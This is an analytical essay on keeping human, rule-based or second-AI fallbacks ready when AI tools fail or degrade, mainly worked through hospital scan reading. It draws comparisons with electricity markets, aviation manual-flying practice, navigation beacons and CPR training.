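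Practice leads to errors as well as costing money. Suppose the doctors read 2 percent of ordinary scans, or 1,900 a year, without the tool. They would misread about 190 of these, compared with about 2 if they used it. Practice would offset those 188 extra errors if it raised success in crises by one percentage point. But if the tool gets only 1.2 times worse in crises, practice would have to raise success by nearly 16 points. Checking the practice scans with the tool afterwards would avoid most of these errors and make practice much easier to justify.

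Electricity markets pay generators to be available. PJM's auction for 2028/29 set a price of $325 per megawatt per day, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. PJM pays only for the capacity it credits, so at that price a 100-megawatt gas turbine would earn about $7.9 million a year with a rating of 67 percent and about $11.3 million with a rating of 95 percent. A hospital could similarly pay a standby radiology company for the work its radiologists can do in a crisis, instead of for the number of radiologists it lists.

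A stricter rating can also be expensive if it reveals a shortage. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the new approach had raised capacity revenues for 2025/26 by 49.1 percent. PJM (2024) replied that nearly all of this increase came from its improved modelling of risk, not the formula for crediting plants. It added that rating plants by their average availability gives them too little reason to perform in extreme conditions. Even at the capped price, the auction for 2028/29 left PJM about 6,800 megawatts below its reserve target.

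### When a fallback makes things worse

So far, the doctors have only replaced bad answers. If they can also override the tool while it is working, they may replace good ones. Let a be the tool's failure rate and s the share of its failures that the doctors correct. Overriding increases the number of errors if the share of correct answers they spoil is greater than

as / (1 − a)

In ordinary conditions, the tool is wrong on 1 percent of scans and the doctors correct 90 percent of those errors. They do more harm than good if they change more than 0.9 percent of the tool's correct answers to wrong ones. In a crisis, when the tool is wrong more often, that threshold rises to 12.5 percent. Doctors have to be more selective about overriding a more accurate tool. If the tool were wrong on only 0.1 percent of ordinary scans, the threshold would fall to 0.09 percent.

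Suppose the doctors change 2 percent of the tool's correct answers to wrong ones in ordinary conditions and 5 percent in crises, which are also guesses. The effective value falls from 52 to 24 percent. If the doctors have also lost skill and correct only 20 percent of the tool's errors in crises, the value falls to −5 percent, so there would be less harm if the hospital used the tool without them. In an outage the tool gives no correct answers for them to change, so the same doctors would still be useful.

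Hatmi's simulation includes a similar case, in which some less skilled employees are right 45 percent of the time on tasks outside the AI's competence, while the AI is right 55 percent of the time. Making these employees rely on their own judgement lowers accuracy even where the AI is weak. The percentages are assumptions, but the same problem could easily occur in a department where the junior doctors have always had the tool.

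A fallback can also do harm by making managers feel safe. A hospital that trusts its doctors to catch errors may buy a cheaper tool, or use the tool on patients for whom it would otherwise have kept a specialist. If this multiplies the loss from the tool's failures by m, having the fallback is worse than having none when

m > 1 / (1 − effective value)

A manager who takes the 90 percent test result as the effective value would accept up to ten times as much risk from the tool. At the true value of 52 percent, the limit is about 2.1 times, and after the skill loss it is 1.3 times. If the fallback is documented but doesn't work in practice, any increase in risk is too much. How often organisations take extra risks for this reason is unknown, so m is a guess. PJM's old ratings show that planners can overestimate a backup even when they have good data.

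### If the AI is reliable enough

Some people would call this effort misplaced because a reliable enough AI makes even a weak fallback unimportant, and the numbers largely support them. If a new tool fails one-tenth as often in all conditions, its expected loss without any fallback is 0.021 per scan, about a fifth of the loss with the old tool and the doctors together. To match that combination without a fallback, the new tool would only have to be 2.1 times as reliable as the old one.

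This remains true even if the better tool makes the doctors worse. If their success in crises falls to 20 percent, the expected loss with the new tool is 0.016, compared with 0.101 for the old tool with skilled doctors. A hospital that refused the new tool to protect its doctors' skills would make a serious mistake. The doctors' effective value is still a percentage of the remaining loss, but that loss is so small that an expensive fallback may not pay for itself. At £1 million a year, even skilled doctors would be worth keeping as a fallback only if an ordinary failure cost more than £921.

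The argument depends on the tool improving in crises too. Suppose its failure rate in ordinary conditions falls from 1 to 0.1 percent but stays at 20 percent in crises. Its overall failure rate drops from 1.95 to 1.1 percent, but the expected loss without a fallback falls by only 4 percent. A supplier's average accuracy figure therefore can't show that a hospital no longer needs its fallback.

Better answers also don't prevent outages. Suppose a tool is never wrong but is unavailable 0.6 percent of the time, the rate that Anthropic's published uptime figure implies for claude.ai. If its outages are unrelated to crises, the expected loss without a fallback is 0.0117 units per scan, or 1,170 a year. The doctors would avert about 810 of these, or 69 percent. To make the doctors unnecessary, the supplier would have to make the service more dependable as well as more accurate.

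The loss from a crisis failure could also grow, for example if the same tool fails at every hospital in a city at once. Suppose it is 200 times the loss from an ordinary failure instead of 20 times. Even with the tool that fails one-tenth as often, the expected loss without a fallback then rises back to 0.201, almost the same as with the old tool.

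## Keeping a fallback working: practice, simpler systems and a second AI

A hospital's emergency plan may say that doctors will read the scans if the AI tool fails. To find out whether they can, the hospital has to take the tool away for a while and check how well they read scans without it. This is unpopular because the tool helps on most days, and patients may be worse off without it.

### Shelby's test and three kinds of dependency

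A human fallback passes Shelby's test only if it has enough staff, they can still work without the AI, and they practise doing so. A hospital can fail because its excellent doctors are all busy on another ward, or because it has a full rota of doctors who have never read a scan without an AI draft.

Shelby also sorts AI tools by how well a firm could manage without them. A tool is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is *degradable* if the service could carry on in a reduced form, by hand or with fixed rules, without exceeding the disruption the firm has decided it can tolerate. It is *irreducible* if nothing can take its place. The worst position is an irreducible tool in a critical service. He advises firms in that position to make sure the board knows, plan how they would leave the supplier, and redesign the service so that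 they can replace the tool.

A tool can become irreducible without any change to its software. In one of Shelby's examples, a chatbot answers a financial firm's customers, and the firm's contact centre has enough staff to take over if the chatbot fails, but the firm may later cut the contact centre to save money. In another, a firm replaces its rule-based check for suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules. Losing a supplier may also be serious if a dozen minor tools all run on its model, even though losing any one of those tools would not be.

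Shelby offers this as a qualitative guide and applies it only to invented cases. The guide also gives each tool a single class, which may not hold in a crisis. A contact centre that can take every call on an ordinary day can take only a third when a banking scare triples the number of callers. A firm would do better to classify its tools twice, once for ordinary days and once for crises.

### Running for 72 hours without AI

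Some people in AI safety want institutions to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. The proposal is most detailed for chemical plants. Each plant would list in advance the conditions for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, readings close to the shutdown limits, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. The operator at the console could then switch it off without asking anyone. The plant would set a target, such as stable manual control within 30 minutes, and time its staff against it. When the AI was switched back on, it would only give advice at first, while people kept control and compared its suggestions with their own decisions. So far the proposal includes an imagined exercise but no results from a real plant.

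A three-day exercise is long enough to test night shifts, handovers and tiredness. It is also longer than most outages of AI services, but far too short to simulate the disruption from an attack like the one on Ireland's health service.

Drills can do harm too. In the illustrative department that reads 100,000 scans a year, a 72-hour drill would cover about 820 scans. Doctors working without the tool would misread about 82 of them, compared with about 1 if they had it. The hospital could avoid most of this harm by keeping the tool running but hiding its results from the doctors, with a supervisor who steps in when they miss something urgent that the tool has found.

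Passing a few drills proves less than it seems to. If a fallback fails in a share p of drills, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a hospital runs four drills and the fallback works every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After twelve successful drills with no failures, that upper limit falls to 22 percent. Both figures assume that the drills are as hard as a real failure. A failed drill is much more informative, because it shows that something needs fixing. Hospitals can also learn more from each drill by counting misread scans and measuring waiting times instead of recording only a pass or a fail.

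### Testing people with bad advice

A drill without the AI tests people for an outage. It does not show how they would cope with a tool that keeps answering but gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for that case. The tester measures how well people do a task, deliberately lowers the quality of the AI's advice, and records how far their performance falls and how much of it returns. The score is

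functional resilience = 1 − average shortfall, as a fraction of the starting level

Liu tried this on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people. In one, people chose chess moves with an AI adviser whose accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth problem. The share of good moves fell from 69.6 percent before the drop to 20.8 percent over the next five problems, then rose to 32.8 percent over the five after that. Those are shortfalls of 70 and 53 percent from the earlier level, which average 61.5 percent, so the score is 0.385. About one person in twelve got back to 90 percent of their earlier level by the end.

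That score probably exaggerates the harm from bad advice, because the baseline was measured when people had good advice. Someone who ignored the bad advice would still have lost the help of the good advice. Two of the other experiments avoid this problem by recording each person's judgement just before and after the advice. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 51 to 34 percent among people judging art, and from 51 to 44 percent among medical professionals doing a dermatology task.

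People who resisted bad advice best in the art experiment tended to do worse when the AI was right. A hospital that trained its doctors to distrust the tool might therefore score well on the stress test but get worse results on ordinary days. Liu recommends reporting both results. In another experiment, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but no better at coping with wrong advice, so a training course can appear to work without improving the fallback.

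### Three options compared

An organisation that finds its fallback inadequate can give its staff more practice, keep a simpler system, or buy a second AI. The table compares these options for the emergency department, using judgements rather than measurements.

| Fallback | What could disable it along with the AI tool | Ready when needed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with a plain image viewer | A crowded department, a network failure | Only if they practise | Doctors' time |
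| Simple rule-based sorting | A power or network failure, bad input data | If someone maintains it | Upkeep, and cruder results |
| A second AI model | A network failure, a shared cloud supplier, errors or jailbreaks common to both models | Within seconds, if the hospital has tested the switch | Subscription and testing |

### How aviation keeps up manual flying

Airlines have the longest experience of asking people to practise work that a machine normally does. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually just take-off and landing. It recommends that airlines encourage them to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when, after considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's fatigue. The FAA advises against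 quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number.

It also warns that the standard exercises may not measure skill very well, because pilots know them by heart. Airlines should include some surprises in them. Accident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors in abnormal events that come more from poor thinking than from poor handling. US airlines must train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation the crew of Air France 447 faced, but the guidance on practicing hand-flying during ordinary flights is not binding.

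Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious about practising manual flying with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do this and to check flight data for any loss of precision. EASA found that airlines' policies range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

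Even where the rules allow practice, pilots may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a training consultancy's survey of just over 20 airlines. Pilots worried that a slightly untidy manual approach would show up in the airline's data monitoring, and the least experienced pilots practised least. Many airlines discouraged or banned manual flying with passengers aboard. The survey is small and its organiser works in pilot training, but the incentive to avoid practice is plausible. Similarly, if a hospital ranks its doctors by speed, few will probably volunteer to read scans without the AI tool.

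### How often people need to practise

*Simulation training in radiation oncology* contrasts commercial pilots' twice-yearly recurrent training with the usual practice in medicine of training people once. For data centres, Weinschenk recommends continuing manual drills with all staff, whatever their job or skill level, but doesn't specify how often would be enough.

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a skill that many people learn but few use often. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retain the skill better when they spread out their practice than when they do it all in one session. One of the larger trials, *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave 475 nursing students four sessions each, spaced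 a day, a week, a month or three months apart. According to Lee, spaced practice led to better chest compressions three months later. Feedback during practice also helped. Many of the 20 studies had design weaknesses, and they measured too many different things for Lee to combine their results.

The best interval between refreshers is unclear. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR on children, found that monthly or more frequent refreshers usually helped, while less frequent ones had mixed results. It also found that as little as two minutes a month might be enough. But frequent sessions cost more and can have high dropout rates. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between refreshers every three months and every six. For rarely performed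 medical procedures, *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* cites some studies in which skills lasted 14 months and others in which they had declined by the six-month mark.

Reading a scan is mostly judgement, which tends to fade faster without use than a short physical routine with a fixed order, such as CPR. A hospital should therefore treat six months as a generous upper limit on how long doctors go without reading scans unaided, until it has its own figures. It can get those figures by testing doctors who have gone different lengths of time without unaided work.

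### What practice costs

Doctors make more errors when they practise reading scans without an AI tool, but a hospital can catch most of the extra errors by showing the doctor the tool's draft after they have written down their own conclusion. Comparing the two also gives the doctor immediate feedback.

The remaining drawback of unaided practice is the time it takes. In the illustrative department, doing 20 percent of the work unaided, as Park and colleagues simulated, would mean reading 19,000 ordinary scans a year without AI. If writing a report from scratch takes six minutes longer than checking a draft, this would add 1,900 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time doctor. Practising on 2 percent of scans would add 190 hours.

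These readings also give the hospital data it needs anyway. Because the doctor hasn't seen the tool's draft, the hospital can count how often both are wrong on the same scan. It can also notice the tool getting worse without any alert. If 2 percent of scans were used for practice, the department would have about 37 practice scans a week. Doctors who misread 10 percent of them would disagree with a sound tool about four times a week. If the tool's error rate rose from 1 to 10 percent, there would be about seven disagreements a week, and a senior doctor who reviewed them would soon see that the tool was causing half.

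Doctors also need occasional practice with a long queue, because reading a scan first on a quiet afternoon does not prepare them for 40 casualties. A hospital can provide this practice by replaying the scans from a past multi-car crash at the pace they originally arrived. A replay puts no patient at risk, and the hospital already knows the right answers.

### The US navigation beacons

A simpler system can be a good fallback because it fails for different reasons. In case aircraft lose satellite navigation, the United States keeps a network of ground radio beacons, called VORs, that still work when satellite signals are jammed. According to the FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, the network is intended to let an aircraft at least 5,000 feet above the ground fly from beacon to beacon until it leaves the affected area, or reach an airport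 within 100 nautical miles where it can land without satellite navigation.

The regulator wanted to save money by closing beacons that this service didn't need. *Backup Navigation During a GPS disruption* (FAA, 2025) reports that the regulator had closed 200 by July 2025 and planned to close another 102, leaving 594. The regulator then ran short of money for the change. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) announced that the programme would end in July 2026 with 215 beacons shut down. The remaining beacons will stay, but most of the equipment is more than 30 years old and the regulator has no contract to replace it. It can keep some beacons running with parts from others.

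The coverage has gaps as well. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to an FAA meeting on charts, explains that test flights found places the signal didn't reach, and that many beacons were out of service. The pattern of gaps is too complicated for pilots to work out, so the proposal would shade the gaps on their charts. Without the test flights, the network's coverage would have seemed better than it was.

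Beacons only help aircraft that can receive them, and according to the FAA's manual for pilots, some private aircraft with advanced satellite receivers don't have to carry beacon receivers. The FAA also urges pilots who have both kinds of receiver to keep practising beacon approaches, so this fallback depends on human skill too. Airliners have a better alternative, a second type of ground station that measures distance. Lawrence reports that the FAA is adding about 123 of these, but the work around airports will continue until 2035.

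The beacons score well on independence but worse on readiness, mainly because of money. When budgets are tight, few people defend spending on a backup that almost nobody uses. For the same reason, a hospital might stop paying for an image viewer that its doctors open twice a year.

### Keeping the old rules

Organisations that replace rule-based software with AI can keep the old software as a fallback. Shelby suggests this for the firm that monitors payments, as long as it maintains the rules. Fraudsters change their methods, so three-year-old rules would miss many newer ones. If the firm runs the old rules alongside the model all year without acting on their results, it will know how well they work before it needs them. Weather services that run physics-based models beside AI ones have a similar arrangement.

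The simple system can do just part of the tool's job. In the earlier example of a tenfold surge, 2,400 requests arrived in an hour, 240 of them urgent, and the team could answer 300. Taking requests in random order, the team would reach about 30 urgent ones. Suppose a crude rule, based on a few tick boxes on the referral form, flags 90 percent of urgent requests and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 432 requests, half of them urgent. If the team took only flagged requests, it would reach about 150 urgent ones, five times as many. These figures are illustrative. A rule like this could run on one old computer in the department, with no supplier or internet connection.

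### The case for a second AI

Advocates of a second AI can fairly say that it avoids most of the problems of a human fallback. It needs no practice and doesn't get tired or forget. It can take over in seconds and, if the supplier has capacity, handle ten times the usual workload. The hospital pays mainly for what it uses.

The figures on outages support keeping a second AI tool. In Wu's registry, some part of Anthropic's developer services was disrupted about 5.2 percent of the time and OpenAI's about 5.5 percent. If the disruptions are independent, both providers are disrupted at once about 0.3 percent of the time, or 25 hours a year, compared with more than 450 hours for either one alone. Suppose the second tool is as accurate as the first one in the 95/5 example and the outages are unrelated to crises. It would avert 89 percent of the harm from an outage of the first tool while it was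 running, or 85 percent if it was itself down 5 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the unaided doctors.

The main weakness of a second AI is that it may fail at the same time as the first, as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students sometimes did. After the outages of 3 September 2026, a customer can't safely assume that another large provider will always be available. Two products may also run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre without the customer knowing. Shelby recommends building software so that the firm can change models easily, which lets it choose a backup with fewer links to the first. An open model on the hospital's own computers would keep working through a supplier's failure or a lost internet connection, but not through a power cut in the building.

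Wrong answers are a harder problem than outages. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give very similar responses to open-ended requests that have no single right answer.

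These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly written questions, so they don't show how often two current models would misread the same scan. The 60 percent figure is also the chance that two models agree when both are wrong, but a hospital needs the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. In the illustrative example with harm included, the doctors avert 52 percent of the loss from the tool's wrong answers. A second AI would do better if it failed on fewer than 48 percent of the scans that the first got wrong, weighted by harm. If the two AIs failed independently of each other within ordinary conditions and within crisis conditions, the second would avert 81 percent of the loss.

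The second AI can only correct these errors if someone knows when to believe it. One method is to run both models on every scan and send disagreements to a doctor. Suppose that in a crisis each model fails on 20 percent of scans and both fail on 10 percent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the scans where both fail, 6 percent of all scans would have an unnoticed error, compared with 20 percent for one model alone. Doctors would have to check 24 percent of the scans. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed, two wrong answers are always the same, so 10 percent of scans would have an unnoticed error. Even with this many shared errors, the method at least halves the number that go unnoticed and lets a small number of doctors concentrate on the doubtful cases.

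A second AI still needs regular testing. The hospital has to check that the connection works, that the second model accepts scans from a new scanner, and that an update hasn't changed its answers. Sending it a sample of real scans every day would cover most of these checks.

### What the law requires

Financial firms have the strictest rules on keeping services running. In the UK, they must identify their important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. These duties have applied in full since 2025 and cover any AI that supports an important service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage and test their information technology, including AI, and to plan how to keep services running during disruption.

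Shelby wants firms to set limits on errors as well as downtime, and to check the model regularly against cases with known answers. UK regulators have declined to write special rules for AI, so each firm must decide what its staff should be able to do without it. UK law also lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, which brings them under direct supervision, and some commentators expect these to include large AI companies. These financial rules don't apply to hospitals.

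The EU AI Act covers hospitals, but it deals with oversight more than fallback. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, though the Act doesn't require those people to be able to do the system's work. Providers may use backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but they don't have to keep a human backup.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU had not yet formally adopted the delay when Shelby wrote in July.

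The most specific advice on fallback is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI that helps run power stations, water plants and other industrial sites. The US cybersecurity agency wrote it with partners including Australia, Britain and Germany. It recommends that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators set thresholds for switching in advance. It also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. But it doesn't suggest how often they should practise or how well they should perform, so a site could follow all of it and still have Shelby's fictional fallback.

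### Dependencies that should not exist

If no fallback can be made to work, operators can avoid relying on the AI. CISA tells them to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they try AI. It also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, partly because they are unreliable and invent answers. Models have improved since December 2025, which weakens those reasons, but a more accurate model can still become unavailable.

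Refusing a tool also has a cost, because people lose its benefits every day. Suppose the tool saves an amount of harm b on each demand while it works, and is unavailable for a share u of the time. Each demand during an outage does L more harm than it would have done if the organisation had never adopted the tool, because the people who used to do the work have gone. Depending on the tool without a fallback is worthwhile if

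L / b < (1 − u) / u

The limit is 19 for a tool that is down 5 percent of the time and about 166 for one that is down 0.6 percent of the time. Many office tasks are well within these limits, since a late report does little harm. A tool that keeps a patient breathing could exceed both. If outages tend to happen during crises, L is higher and fewer dependencies are worth creating.

This rule assumes the organisation can reverse its decision. Once it has dismissed its specialists and closed its training programme, it may have to keep a tool it would no longer choose. That is a reason to introduce AI gradually in critical services and to keep the old method until the new one has been through at least one bad period.

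### Are people in reserve poor value?

The opposite view is that organisations should stop paying people to wait for failures that hardly ever happen. The aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault have made a version of this argument. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* describes a plan they back to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Some long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four, at a time when pilots are scarce. But EASA called single-pilot operations "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. UK air traffic managers made a similar calculation to the aircraft makers' about their own backup when they decided against 200 extra staff.

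The argument becomes stronger when a second AI is available, because people are then essential only when both AIs are down. In the 25 hours a year from Wu's counts, the illustrative department would receive about 285 scans. If those hours are unrelated to crises, the doctors would avert about 386 units of harm. Counting only outages, a fallback that costs £1 million a year would be worth keeping if an ordinary failure cost more than about £2,600. If all 25 hours fell in crises, that threshold would drop to about £350, so the value of the people still depends heavily on when the outages happen.

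But most of that £1 million pays for extra staff, and a hospital can use the doctors it already has as a fallback. Keeping them in practice on 2 percent of scans takes 190 hours, which costs £19,000 at an assumed £100 an hour. At that price, the fallback pays for itself if an ordinary failure costs more than about £50, even when the two AIs fail together only by chance. No experiment has yet shown that 2 percent is enough practice, and doctors without extra colleagues may do worse than the example assumes. Still, the case against a human fallback is much weaker when existing doctors keep in practice than when the hospital hires spare staff.
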